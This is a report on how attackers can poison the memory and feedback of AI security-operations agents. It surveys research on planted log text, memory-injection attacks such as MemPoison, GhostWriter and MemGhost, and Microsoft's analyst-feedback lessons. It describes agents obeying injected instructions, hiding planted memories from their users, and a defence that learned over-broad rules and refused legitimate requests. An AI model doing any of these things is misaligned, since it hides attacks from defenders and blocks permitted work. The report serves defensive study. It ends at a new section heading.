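# Poisoned memory and analyst feedback in AI security agents

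## What do security agents remember, and how does it get there?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems and investigates signs of attack. Vendors now sell language-model agents that do part of this work. These security agents read an alert, query other security tools for context and record a verdict, in some products without waiting for human approval. Some also keep what they learn from one alert to the next, such as which server runs the backups, how a similar case ended last month or what an analyst corrected. Persistent memory is anything an agent stores in one session and uses in a later one, and a memory write is the step that saves it.

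An attacker who plants a false belief in the agent's memory, such as "this address belongs to a supplier", may go unnoticed when the agent relies on it months later, without doing anything at that moment. Researchers call this attack poisoning. How hard it is depends on where the agent keeps the belief, who can write there, and what happens to an alert before anyone looks at it.

### One alert, from detection to closure

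The raw material is telemetry, meaning the logs, emails and event records that security tools collect. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports of large companies taking in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. Detection rules, often hundreds or thousands of them, check this data and raise an alert when they match a suspicious pattern. Each alert then goes through triage, which means deciding whether it shows a real attack and what to do about it. In a conventional security operations center (SOC), a first-tier analyst does this and passes harder cases to higher tiers. Whoever closes the case records a verdict, called the disposition.

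*Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (Saju and Azim, 2026) reproduces a closed ticket from a small case. A machine had sent traffic to an address in Germany that serves as an exit from Tor, a network that hides where connections come from. The analyst found a single connection with very few bytes, noted that the same thing had happened before, and closed the ticket as an unsuccessful external attack. The paper's language-model system reached the same conclusion. The analyst's note about earlier occurrences means that SOCs were consulting their own past cases before any agent did it for them.

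Saju and Azim's system chooses among seven closure codes. Four cover attacks by outsiders or insiders that succeeded or failed, and one covers escalations that got no response. The other two, "false positive" and "benign positive", both mean that nothing bad happened. A false positive is a false alarm, while a benign positive is a correct detection of something harmless, such as the authorised penetration test that Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks* give as an example. Microsoft says analysts will generally want to ignore alerts in a similar category, "informational, expected activity", but should expect to see them again, in case a real attacker causes the next one. Storing a belief that some activity is normal conflicts with that advice, because the belief also applies the next time, whoever is behind the activity.

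According to Microsoft, its Security Alert Triage Agent runs automatically when a supported alert appears. It marks alerts it judges malicious as true positives and leaves the incidents open for an analyst, while it marks alerts it judges harmless as false positives and resolves them. If the agent mistakes an attack for a false alarm, the alert therefore leaves the open queue, and a person can catch the mistake only by reviewing closed alerts. Microsoft (2026) has extended the agent from phishing reports to identity and cloud alerts, though the newer alert types are still in preview.

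### Why teams want memory

Few security alerts come from real attacks. In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement in one large SOC that linked only about 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks. At that rate, 10,000 alerts would contain one attack, and a triage system that judged 99% of both harmful and harmless alerts correctly would still raise about 100 false alarms. Tired analysts skim alerts or write blanket rules that hide whole classes of them, and Ndichu and colleagues warn that capable attackers can exploit these blind spots.

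Many of the false alarms are also repeats of the same alarm. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) uses the term "benign triggers" for alerts where a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that environment. An analyst can dismiss these alerts only after checking local context, which a language model lacks unless somebody supplies it. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, and one manager described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft, and the model had no information showing that these were scheduled jobs.

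One stored sentence about the backup server would stop those alerts. A data thief would want the agent to believe the same thing about another server.

Vendors base their sales case on this kind of local knowledge. Dropzone AI, which sells a security agent, compares a veteran analyst, who recognises a login from Singapore as the finance chief's quarterly trip, with an equally skilled newcomer who escalates it as a stolen password. It claims that memory cuts false positives by 70%, which matches one unnamed customer's drop from 400 a day to 120. It gives no method for either figure, so the claim is weak evidence of how much memory helps in general.

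### Five places where a belief can sit

The simplest kind of memory is a store of written facts about hosts, accounts and tools, such as Dropzone AI's commercial *Context Memory*. In its guide, the company tells customers to record what a thing is, who owns it and how people normally use it. An entry might note that a certain device is a decoy for outside attackers, or that a named employee may run certutil.exe, a Windows certificate tool that intruders also use to fetch files. When an analyst changes a verdict or confirms that an alert was malicious, the agent condenses the outcome and the analyst's notes into entries. Staff can also type facts in by hand or import them in bulk from wikis and ticketing systems. According to the marketing page, but not the guide, the agent also stores details after it judges an activity legitimate itself. If the product works that way, a wrong verdict can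 enter memory as fact without human review.

When a new alert arrives, the agent searches these entries by similarity of meaning, not exact wording. Dropzone warns that this can lead the agent to apply a fact to people it doesn't cover. For example, a note that the engineering team works in North America might influence how the agent interprets an IT administrator's login from Paris. The company also insists that entries are evidence, not decision logic, since a firm may allow a VPN provider even though a particular use of it is suspicious. Maintaining that distinction presumably depends on how well the model weighs the entry in each case.

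Dropzone AI sets no limit on the number of entries and advises periodic clean-up. To help with this, each entry has an optional expiry date and a source type (a form, a chat message, an edit to an investigation, or an import), according to the company's technical documentation. The published entry format has no field for the person who wrote the fact.

Case memory keeps records of whole past investigations. Saju and Azim indexed two years of closed tickets and the team's written procedures in a database searchable by meaning. For each new incident, their system retrieves the most similar old cases and puts them into the model's prompt. Their best configuration predicted the closure code correctly 90.0% of the time. The configurations they compared differed in the fresh log evidence and the mix of models, so we can't tell from this result what the old tickets contributed. The analysts' own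 codes also served as the answer key, so a system that repeated an old mistake would have been marked correct.

A lesson is a plain-language instruction that an agent derives from analyst feedback and applies to later alerts. Microsoft's triage agent keeps such lessons for reported emails.

Exclusions, suppression rules and allowlists predate language models, but they also store beliefs. An exclusion is a condition in a detection rule that stops it from alerting. A suppression rule hides or closes alerts after a detection has fired, and an allowlist names senders, files, addresses or accounts that the tools treat as safe. A false belief stored in any of these can hide an attack without fooling the agent, because the agent may never see the alert. Microsoft tells customers to switch off any "tuning rules" that resolve alerts they want the triage agent to handle, because the agent skips alerts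 that are already resolved.

Packt's *Managing MDI exclusions*, on Microsoft's identity-monitoring product, contrasts a global exclusion, which keeps an address, domain, device or user out of every alert, with an exclusion for a single rule, which leaves a smaller blind spot. Microsoft lists an exclusion as the last step in dealing with a false positive, to be used only if necessary. Microsoft also supplies some rules itself. According to itelio's *New built in alert tuning rules for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, a set of built-in rules became active by default on 18 February 2026. They resolve some low-severity alerts automatically and turn others into background records that raise no incident. Administrators can inspect and disable each rule.

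The last store is a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system by Turcotte and colleagues that imitates analysts' past decisions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones. Microsoft tells customers that classifying alerts helps train its endpoint product. A wrong verdict learned this way is not stored in the weights as text that someone could read or delete.

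| Store | Who or what writes it | How a later alert brings it into use | How it goes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written facts | Analysts, bulk imports, and the agent when it condenses notes | The agent searches for entries close in meaning | Someone archives or deletes the entry, or it expires |
| Case memory | Whoever closes cases; software then indexes the tickets | The system adds the most similar old cases to the prompt | Someone removes the indexed copy; deleting the original ticket may not do it |
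| Lessons | The agent, from an analyst's feedback | The agent applies the lesson to alerts that fit it | In Microsoft's agent, an administrator rejects the feedback, or removing the agent deletes all of it |
| Exclusions, suppression rules, allowlists | Administrators, rule writers and vendors | The tool applies them automatically, often before the agent runs | Someone edits or disables the rule |
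| Model weights | A training run over past verdicts | Every prediction draws on them | There is no entry to delete; the owner retrains or restores an older version |

### Who can plant a false belief

The attacker who matters most is an outsider who can choose some of the text and events the team sees but cannot write to any store directly. Many people are in that position because telemetry records text that strangers send, such as the subject line of an email, the name of an uploaded file, or a username typed into a login page.

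*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose agents, sets out the route from such text to a stored belief in two short formulas. Let $\tau_t$ be everything that the agent read and did in session $t$, and $M_t$ the state of its memory afterwards. Then

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $U$ is the memory write, $\rho$ is retrieval, $x_t$ is the new request and $c_t$ is whatever retrieval hands to the agent for it. The attacker alters one thing that the agent observes in one early session. They leave alone the system prompt, the user's requests, the memory software and all later tool results. But the altered observation is part of $\tau_t$, so $U$ may carry it into $M_t$, and $\rho$ may return it in any session after that. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies general assistants, uses the name "sleeper" poisoning for this delayed form, in which a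 false memory lies dormant and resurfaces across later conversations.

An outsider can plant a memory through indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in data that a language model reads while doing its task. Because the model receives both its operator's instructions and the data as text, it may follow an instruction it finds in the data, such as one to remember something. An outsider may also plant a memory without an instruction, by using a plausible false statement or a series of harmless-looking events from which the agent learns to treat a pattern as normal.

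Two attackers are in a stronger position. One has taken over an analyst's account and can change verdicts and write notes that the agent will treat as expert correction. The other is an insider who has that access legitimately and knows which explanations colleagues accept without checking. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) treats attacks that need direct access to the agent or its store as impractical, because the attacker would first have to obtain the user's credentials. That is a fair judgement for the personal assistants it studies, which serve one person each, but less so for a SOC, where several people have accounts that can teach the agent and stolen credentials are among the things the team investigates.

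The boundary between poisoning and ordinary bad luck is also less sharp than these positions suggest, because an accurate entry can help an attacker too. If the entry allowing a named employee to run certutil.exe is true, an attacker who later steals that employee's account gets the same permission without having planted anything.

Practitioners already worry about prompt injection and data poisoning. Thurner and colleagues left both off the list of risks they showed their interviewees, but the interviewees kept raising them.

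### Missed attacks and blocked work

A false belief can make the agent dismiss a real attack, which leaves the intruder active in the network. It can also make the defence so strict that it stops legitimate work. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees gave the examples of blocking a partner's domain and isolating a critical server.

Most of the practitioners feared missed attacks more than false alarms, and a majority wanted language models to lean towards false alarms, reasoning that a person can review and dismiss them. This reasoning holds as long as the agent only makes recommendations. Once the agent can block a domain on its own, an attacker could also use false alarms to disrupt a business.

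Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, measured the harm from over-strict rules, though they tested a general-purpose agent in a simulated Slack workspace, not a security agent. The agent ran under a defence called SED, which reviews each finished episode, writes a general rule if it judges the episode harmful, and applies that rule from then on. Noor and Jiang hid an instruction in content the agent fetched, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent did so. SED correctly judged the episode harmful, but the rule it wrote was so broad that it treated adding anyone to a channel as suspect.

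The agent completed all 50 legitimate membership and invitation requests in the test before the planted episode, but only 18 of 50 afterward. It refused at least one legitimate request in each of the ten poisoned runs, while it handled unrelated tasks as before and the original injection failed in all 60 attempts. In a second batch of runs, success fell only to 52%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the effect appeared in every run of both batches. The attack works only if the agent first falls for the injection. Two newer models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, ignored it every time, so SED had nothing to learn from.

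Noor and Jiang also found that SED sometimes judged innocent behaviour harmful, such as adding an internal colleague, and could learn a needless prohibition with no attacker present. They did not measure how often either happened. Five more direct attempts to corrupt the defence failed, including forged evidence and a flood of extra memories meant to bury a useful rule. SED learns only from episodes it considers harmful, so its memory fills with prohibitions and its errors lean towards refusal, which may partly explain why these attempts failed. A triage memory that mostly holds reasons to dismiss alerts would tend to err towards dismissing them, but Noor and Jiang did not test one.

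## Can text planted in logs and emails become a stored false fact?

An outsider's text can cause a security agent to close an alert only if the text reaches the agent, the agent writes it to persistent memory, a later alert triggers retrieval of the stored entry, and the agent acts on that entry.

Suppose an attacker wants to probe a company's servers in May without being investigated. Companies routinely scan their own networks for weaknesses, and analysts close the resulting alerts as benign positives, so the attacker tries to pass off one of their own machines as an approved scanner. In March they send the company traffic odd enough to raise a minor alert, and in one of the traffic's text fields they write that the sending address belongs to the contractor who runs the company's vulnerability scans. The agent reads that field with the rest of the evidence, finds no harm done and closes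 the alert. It then condenses what it learned into a note that the address is an approved scanner, omitting that the only source for this was the sender. In May the address starts probing servers and a detection rule fires. The agent searches its memory for the address, finds the note and closes the alert.

This attack can break down at any point. The logging system might cut the field short, so that the claim never reaches the agent. The agent might ignore the claim, or save it with the words "according to the sender". In May the search might return other entries instead, or the agent might find the note and still check it against the company's own list of scanners. The chance that the whole attack works is therefore a product:

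$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{write} \mid \text{reach}) \times P(\text{retrieve} \mid \text{write}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{retrieve})$$

where the bar means "given that the step before it succeeded". With made-up values of 0.5, 0.98, 0.3 and 0.2, the product is 0.029. A researcher who measured only the memory write would report a success rate of 98% for an attack that works about 3% of the time.

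The low product shouldn't reassure defenders much, because sending traffic costs almost nothing. If an attacker made 30 attempts and each had an independent 3% chance, at least one would succeed about 60% of the time. But real attempts aren't independent, because a logging system that drops the field will drop it all 30 times. An average of 3% could therefore mean that every company is slightly exposed or that a few are highly exposed.

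The formulas for the memory write $U$ and retrieval $\rho$ in *MemoryDojo* cover the middle of this chain. The benchmark has symbols for the two ends as well:

$$\tilde{o}_{t_0,i} = o_{t_0,i} \parallel p , \qquad \psi(\tau_t) = 1$$

Here $t_0$ is the session in which the attacker's text arrives (the March alert) and $t$ is a later session (the May alert). The $i$-th tool result in March is $o_{t_0,i}$, the attacker's text is $p$, and $\parallel$ joins the two into the altered result $\tilde{o}_{t_0,i}$. $U$ updates the memory from the session's record, $\tau_{t_0}$, which includes the altered result. In May, $\rho$ searches that memory using the new alert as the query. The test $\psi$ is 1 if the agent did what the attacker wanted in session $t$, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark inserts $p$ directly into a tool result, so it doesn't test the first step.

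### Reaching the agent

Security logs are designed to record text that attackers supply. Someone who probes a web server, for instance, chooses the page address they request and the browser name they report. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted instructions in such fields and measured their effect on a model doing SOC work. They gave gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, artificial logs modelled on two public datasets and asked it to classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response. Every test condition used 200 logs, 120 of which showed attacks such as password guessing or database tampering, and the planted text went into one field of each malicious log. The model had no tools or memory, so it could read logs as a security agent would but could not investigate further.

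Pandey and Bhujang sort planted text into four classes. A direct override tells the model to disregard its instructions. A persona hijack claims to come from someone with authority, such as the SOC's administrator. Context manipulation imitates the layout of the prompt, so the log entry appears to end and a verdict to follow. An obfuscated payload disguises an instruction as encoded data.

Direct overrides never made the model classify an attack as benign, and obfuscated payloads failed at every task. The table gives the share of malicious logs on which the other two classes succeeded. The defences mark log fields as untrusted data, and two versions add either a filter for suspicious keywords or a fixed answer format.

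| Task | Planted text | No defence | Fields marked untrusted | Marked, with keyword filter | Marked, with fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Persona hijack | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify | Context manipulation | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise | Persona hijack | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise | Context manipulation | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend | Persona hijack | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
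| Recommend | Context manipulation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Each figure is uncertain by 7 to 9 percentage points either way, so the smaller differences between defences may be noise, but the larger effects are real within this set-up. The obfuscated payloads are a rough control, since they also added text to the logs and the model still recognised every attack.

The persona hijack is the closest match to the scanner claim, since both present the activity as already approved. Telling the model that log fields are untrusted cut the hijack's success rate at classification from 68% to 15%.

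For a system with memory, the summaries are more worrying. In the 96% condition the model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but it never labelled an attack benign outright. An agent that saves a summary at the end of each case would store these misleading accounts, and a check for false "benign" labels would miss them. Pandey and Bhujang did not connect their model to a memory, so this last point is an inference.

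They also built a simulated analyst using rates from earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time, but the real model's rate was 0%. The rates they measured could go out of date just as quickly, so the 68% is not a reliable estimate for a model from 2026. Real logs are also messier than theirs because collection software truncates and reformats fields, which could break a planted instruction or, less often, help it.

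*Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour of Salesforce at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, describes a study of a real pipeline. Seymour catalogued which attacker-controlled fields make it into a working log-search system and tested whether text in each one steers the agents built on that system. The abstract lists suppressed detections, decoy investigations, blocked analysis and attacker-chosen tool calls, but it gives no rates, so we can't get a value for $P(\text{reach})$ from it.

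### Getting the agent to write it down

A model that reads a false claim doesn't necessarily save it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways an agent comes to write to memory. The agent may obey an instruction in the text to remember something. It may follow its developers' standing order to save whatever seems useful. It may keep the planted text as a main point when it condenses a long session to free up room. Or it may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Only the first requires the attacker to write a command. The scanner claim would more likely be saved through the standing order or the condensing, because triage memory is meant to hold facts such as who owns an address.

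Dash and colleagues tested this with 3,240 cases on two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, they planted one text in a file, web page, email or similar source. A second model then checked whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's point. When it did, the researchers opened a new session, asked a related question and checked whether the answer reflected the planted entry. In the table, "used" is the share of written entries that influenced the later session. The "both" columns multiply the two rates.

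| Planted text | OpenClaw: written | used | both | Hermes: written | used | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Command that takes effect when the user next agrees | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Claim repeated until condensing keeps it | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| Plausible false fact, no command | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
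| Forged record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| Task that leaves a poisoned procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58% | 62% | 36% |

On OpenClaw, the delayed command entered memory nearly four times as often as the plain command, but the agent rarely used what the delayed command had planted, so the two had almost the same overall success rate. The scanner claim is in the category of plausible false facts. In that category, the same text on the same model worked about once in 200 tries on one agent and about once in four on the other.

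Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in design. Hermes saves more freely, condenses its memory sooner, and loads what it has stored at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. Products such as Dropzone AI's, which search memory whenever an alert arrives, are closer to Hermes in how they retrieve memory.

The researchers measured these rates with the planted text already in the agent's input. For emails, Slack messages and web pages, they pasted the text beside the user's question, labeled as untrusted external data, instead of making the agent fetch it. The label may have lowered the rates, and skipping the fetch may have raised them.

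An attacker who leaves out the command gives filters built to spot injected instructions less to find. A false claim that an address belongs to a scanning contractor, for example, contains no instruction. PromptArmor, a defence that asks a large model to look for such instructions, flagged 84% of the planted texts in the table's first three rows and 42% of the others. *When Agents Remember Too Much* found a wider gap. PromptArmor running on GPT-5.4-mini caught 85% of emails that gave orders and 6% of emails that stated the same falsehood politely. A second filter, DataFilter, caught none of either kind.

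### Memory that keeps only some of what it reads

Early research on memory poisoning mostly did not examine how agents decide what to save. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack in which the attacker uses ordinary queries and has no direct access to the memory store. The attacker asks a question and attaches reasoning steps that lead from the victim's topic to an answer the attacker chose. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the attached reasoning each time, until the agent produces the faulty reasoning largely by itself. The agent saves the exchange and may retrieve it as an example to follow when a later user asks about the victim's topic.

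Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, object that this unrealistically assumes the memory keeps whatever people type. Many current memory systems have a model pick out the important facts and reword them, then discard the rest. To see how much this matters, Wang and colleagues reran MINJA on a personal, a medical and a financial assistant, each with 2,000 harmless entries already in memory.

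When the memory kept everything, MINJA's text always got in, and the three assistants gave the attacker's answer to 45%, 6% and 29% of the test questions. With three memory systems that select and reword what they store, the range was 1% to 26%. When the financial assistant used one of these systems, LangMem, the text entered memory in 98% of attempts, but the attack succeeded in only 1%. The extraction step had kept pieces of the reasoning chain but lost the links between them. Wang and colleagues were comparing MINJA with their own attack and may not have tuned MINJA as carefully as its inventors would have, but this failure follows from how the selection works.

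The MemPoison attack gets around the selection in three ways. It puts a trigger phrase and the false content in one sentence that makes sense only as a whole, so the extractor keeps both or neither. It makes the trigger resemble a name, because models that reword text tend to leave names unchanged. It also tunes the trigger so that the memory system rates any text containing it as close in meaning to the planted entry and far from ordinary entries. With a single planted entry, MemPoison succeeded on 77% to 95% of the test questions containing the trigger, across all three selective memories and all three assistants. When the researchers removed the binding sentence, the trigger and the content still entered one of the memories in about half of the attempts, but none of the test questions retrieved them.

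Wang and colleagues also planted the false content with no trigger. The selective memories stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts but never retrieved it, because nothing in the test questions pointed to it. The scanner claim avoids this problem because it contains the same address that will appear in the May alert, which gives the attacker a trigger without having to design one. Triggers that resembled a place, person or organisation also worked better than ordinary words, which had a 68% attack success rate. A selective memory would probably preserve addresses and host names too, though Wang and colleagues didn't test any.

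The choice of model can matter more than the choice of memory system. In a further test on Hermes, the attacker presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. The attack succeeded 96% of the time when GPT-4o wrote and read the memory, and 71% of the time with GPT-5.4. With Claude Opus 4.6 it succeeded only 12% of the time, mostly because the model declined to save the recommendation. But when separate software saved it and Opus only answered from the stored memory, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may protect a model better when it decides what to store than when it uses what is already stored. That seems plausible for harmful medical advice, but a cautious model has far less reason to reject a note about who owns an address.

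In these tests the attacker was talking to the agent. That matches cases where a SOC's agent is in a shared chat channel or the attacker has taken over an analyst's account. The tests are weaker evidence about attackers who can only send traffic.

### Coming back at the right moment

The attack in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, which its inventors named GhostWriter, needs only an email or a calendar invitation. The attacker first picks the request that they want to hijack, such as "send an email to the client". They then write a message containing the false information and keep rewriting it until it resembles requests of that kind closely enough, according to this score:

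$$\text{Score}(p, T, E) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{q \in T} \cos\big(E(p), E(q)\big)$$

$T$ is a collection of texts on the same topic as the target request, for instance from a public archive of company email. $E$ turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. $\cos$ measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The score is the average similarity between the planted message $p$ and the texts in $T$. The embedding model used to compute the score differed from the one in the victims' memory, so the attacker did not need to know the victims' set-up. Someone targeting a security agent could test planted text in the same way, since many detection rules and their alert titles are public.

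The researchers tested 16 scenarios on email and calendar assistants built around five memory systems, each running on four models, after filling the memories with a simulated working week. The planted content entered memory about 98% of the time, and the attack changed the agent's later behaviour at an average rate of about 60%. The first figure is high mostly because the assistants save nearly everything that arrives, so an attacker has little filtering to get past. The lowest rates of later influence, between 28% and 63% depending on the model, came from ExpeL, which stores past attempts as examples rather than facts. If that carries over to SOCs, a false note in a list of facts would be more dangerous than the same claim inside an old ticket. However, ExpeL followed an ordinary prompt injection in the same session 92% of the time.

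*MemoryDojo* measures retrieval and action separately, so the multiplication can be checked on real data. Its agents, which ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, read one planted instruction in their first session and then did ordinary office, banking, travel or Slack tasks. Four of the five memory systems stored some version of the instruction in at least 97% of runs, but what happened afterwards varied widely. A-MEM, which searches notes on whole sessions, retrieved the instruction in 90% of later tasks, and the agent followed it in 23% of those, or 21% of all later tasks. Graphiti stored the instruction almost as often but retrieved it in only 33% of later tasks, and the agent followed it in 8% of all later tasks. Graphiti keeps a full copy of each session but answers searches with short extracted facts. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the whole instruction was in the copy but missing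 from the extracted facts.

When the researchers let a stronger model improve the wording for each memory system, the biggest change was in how often the agent followed the instruction after retrieving it. With a system called Letta, that rate rose from 24% to 64%. The improved wording did not work everywhere. On GPT-5.4-mini with Graphiti, the instruction entered memory in every run and was retrieved in 38% of later tasks, but it influenced only 0.3% of them.

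The attack also weakens when the memory store already holds many conversations. After about 50 earlier conversations, the instruction influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system, and the rate fell to zero with Letta. The 5.3% came from Memora, where the instruction still influenced at least one later task in 45% of runs. The 5.3% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who needs a particular alert dismissed, while the 45% figure is closer for one who can keep triggering alerts until one is dismissed.

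A SOC's memory will soon hold far more than 50 sessions, but a planted entry can still surface in a large memory. In the MemPoison tests, Wang and colleagues increased the number of harmless entries from 1,000 to 7,000, and their single planted entry still came up first for more than 95% of the questions that contained its trigger. This is compatible with *MemoryDojo*'s finding, because *MemoryDojo*'s instructions had to surface during tasks that often had little to do with them, while MemPoison's questions contained the trigger. The May alert resembles MemPoison's questions because it contains the address. However, similarity search can confuse two addresses that differ by one digit, so the match may be less precise than with a trigger tuned by computer.

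### One email, from delivery to effect

The most complete demonstration is MemGhost, an attack described in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The attacker sends one email to someone whose personal assistant reads the inbox, without knowing which model the assistant runs on. The attacker gets no reply from the assistant and no second try. The attack counts as a success only if the assistant stores the false memory, doesn't reveal this in its visible reply, and acts differently in a later session because of the memory.

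Since an attacker can't practise on the victim, Zhang and colleagues built a stand-in assistant and trained a model to write emails that attack it. The training rewarded the model according to whether the email planted the false memory and whether the assistant's reply avoided mentioning it. The trained model writes an email for a new target in a single attempt. The researchers sent the emails through a real mail server, mixed in with harmless ones. On 56 test cases not used in training, the attack succeeded in 49 (87.5%) against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 40 (71.4%) against an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

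In Dash and colleagues' tests, false facts planted without a command had almost no effect on OpenClaw. The MemGhost tests used a different model and a different definition of success, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the attacker's effort probably explains much of the gap. Dash and colleagues took their planted texts from a fixed set of types, whereas MemGhost's emails come from a model trained specifically to write them. A low success rate for simple attacks is therefore poor evidence that an agent is safe.

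The test favours the attacker in two ways. The researchers chose each later question to bring out the planted memory, so retrieval is easier than in ordinary use. The test also uses a personal assistant, which reads its owner's email in order to act on it.

A security agent could be harder to fool because it reads email that somebody has reported as suspicious, and its developers will normally have told it to look for deception. But it also handles hostile text all day, often with nobody watching the individual run, and much of its memory exists to record why something is harmless. These experiments don't show which set of factors matters more.

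None of these studies followed planted text through all four steps in a security agent. Pandey and Bhujang used security tasks but no memory. Seymour tested agents on a production system, but the abstract doesn't mention memory. Dash, Wang and Zhang, with their colleagues, tested general-purpose agents or assistants for other kinds of work, as did the GhostWriter and *MemoryDojo* studies. The story of the scanner in March and May is therefore an extrapolation from parts that researchers have tested separately.

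The least certain step in this attack is getting the claim saved to memory. Retrieval should be fairly easy when the alert names the address, and *MemoryDojo* and GhostWriter both show agents acting on a fair share of what they retrieve. Whether a security agent would save a claim it found in the evidence depends on how the vendor built it. If the agent saves its own conclusions after closing a case, as Dropzone AI's marketing page describes, the planted sentence can go from the log into memory without a person reviewing it. If only analysts' notes and corrections produce entries, the attacker has to get the claim past an analyst first.

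## How does an analyst's correction become a lasting lesson, and who can corrupt it?

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent follows the stricter design, in which only an analyst can add a claim to memory. So far the agent learns only from corrections to its verdicts on reported emails, not those on identity or cloud alerts.

### From a changed verdict to a saved lesson

Say a company has switched to a new benefits provider, and the agent marks the provider's first email to staff as phishing. An analyst reads the agent's explanation, knows about the switch and disagrees. According to Microsoft, the correction then goes through five steps:

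1. The analyst changes the classification. To teach the agent, they must choose either true positive (phishing) or false positive (not malicious).
2. They write down the reason. If they save now, the system keeps the reason for audit and the agent learns nothing from it.
3. They tick an option to use the feedback to teach the agent.
4. They ask for an evaluation. The agent rewrites the reason as a lesson and displays it, and the software checks whether the feedback is relevant and whether it conflicts with earlier feedback.
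5. If the lesson matches what they meant, they save it to the agent's memory.

The relevance check filters out feedback that the agent can't use or that concerns something other than the email under review. Microsoft's example is a remark about the sender in the incident's second alert. The conflict check compares new feedback with what analysts have said about similar emails. If they conflict, the analyst can reword the new feedback or get the old feedback rejected. An analyst can teach the agent only once per alert.

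Neither check tests whether the reason is true. The only safeguard against a false reason is the analyst, who writes the reason, approves the lesson and saves it. Microsoft describes no second approver.

When a later email resembles the email that led to a lesson, the agent uses the lesson as "supporting evidence" for its verdict. Microsoft doesn't say how heavily the agent weighs a lesson against other evidence, such as a link to a malicious site. A false lesson could hide an attack if it outweighed the link, but otherwise it would matter only in close cases.

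All six of Microsoft's examples of well-written feedback would make the agent stricter, for instance by requiring that benefits emails come from one particular domain. In daily work, analysts' corrections probably make it more lenient. Because only suspected phishing stays open, the mistakes analysts come across are mostly false alarms, and correcting a false alarm teaches the agent what to dismiss. A missed phishing email produces a lesson only if someone finds it among the closed alerts. There are many of these, since more than 90% of reported emails in most organisations turn out to be false alarms, according to *Announcing Public Preview* on Microsoft's blog (cristinadagamah, 2025).

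The documented steps require an analyst to opt in each time before the agent learns, although the same post claimed that the agent becomes more accurate with every interaction. These steps have stayed the same since May 2026. Microsoft's training page from June describes the same process, and the company's Ignite announcements in November mention no change to feedback or lessons. The only relevant change since May concerns permissions.

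### Who can teach the agent, and who can undo a lesson

Microsoft lists the permissions that each action requires:

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| View past feedback | Read access to Security Copilot (the product the agent belongs to), basic security data and email metadata, or the Security Administrator role |
| Teach the agent | The agent's own permissions or higher: all the read access above, plus reading email content and managing alerts |
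| Reject a lesson | Security Administrator |
| Set up, pause or remove the agent | Security Administrator |

Anyone who normally works on reported emails probably has permission to teach the agent. Fewer people should hold the Security Administrator role in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system.

In June 2026 Microsoft narrowed the agent's permission from reading all emails to reading only those associated with alerts, according to Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's own notes. This limits what an attacker could read by hijacking the agent. But anyone teaching the agent needs at least its level of access, so the change probably also lowers the bar for teaching. Microsoft presents the narrower permission as useful for first-tier analysts, some of whom may have lacked the broader one. If Microsoft applies the old rule to the new permission,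 more accounts can now teach the agent, which gives someone stealing an account more to choose from. The alternative, giving junior analysts access to everyone's mail so that they can correct the agent, would be worse.

There is a good reason to make rejecting a lesson harder than teaching one: someone who steals an ordinary analyst's account can't remove the honest lessons. But an honest analyst who finds a false lesson can't remove it either. The conflict check adds to the problem because it favours whichever lesson came first. If an attacker has already taught the agent that a certain sender is legitimate, an analyst who later tries to teach the opposite may get a conflict message. They then have to find an administrator or reword the correction until it no longer contradicts the false lesson. However, the message gives the ID of the earlier feedback, so it may be how the team discovers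 the false lesson.

Clearing out poisoned feedback is slow because Microsoft's system handles entries one at a time. If a stolen account had saved 40 lessons, an administrator would have to work out which entries to distrust, then open and reject each one. Removing the agent would be quicker but would also delete the honest corrections.

### Learning from every closed case

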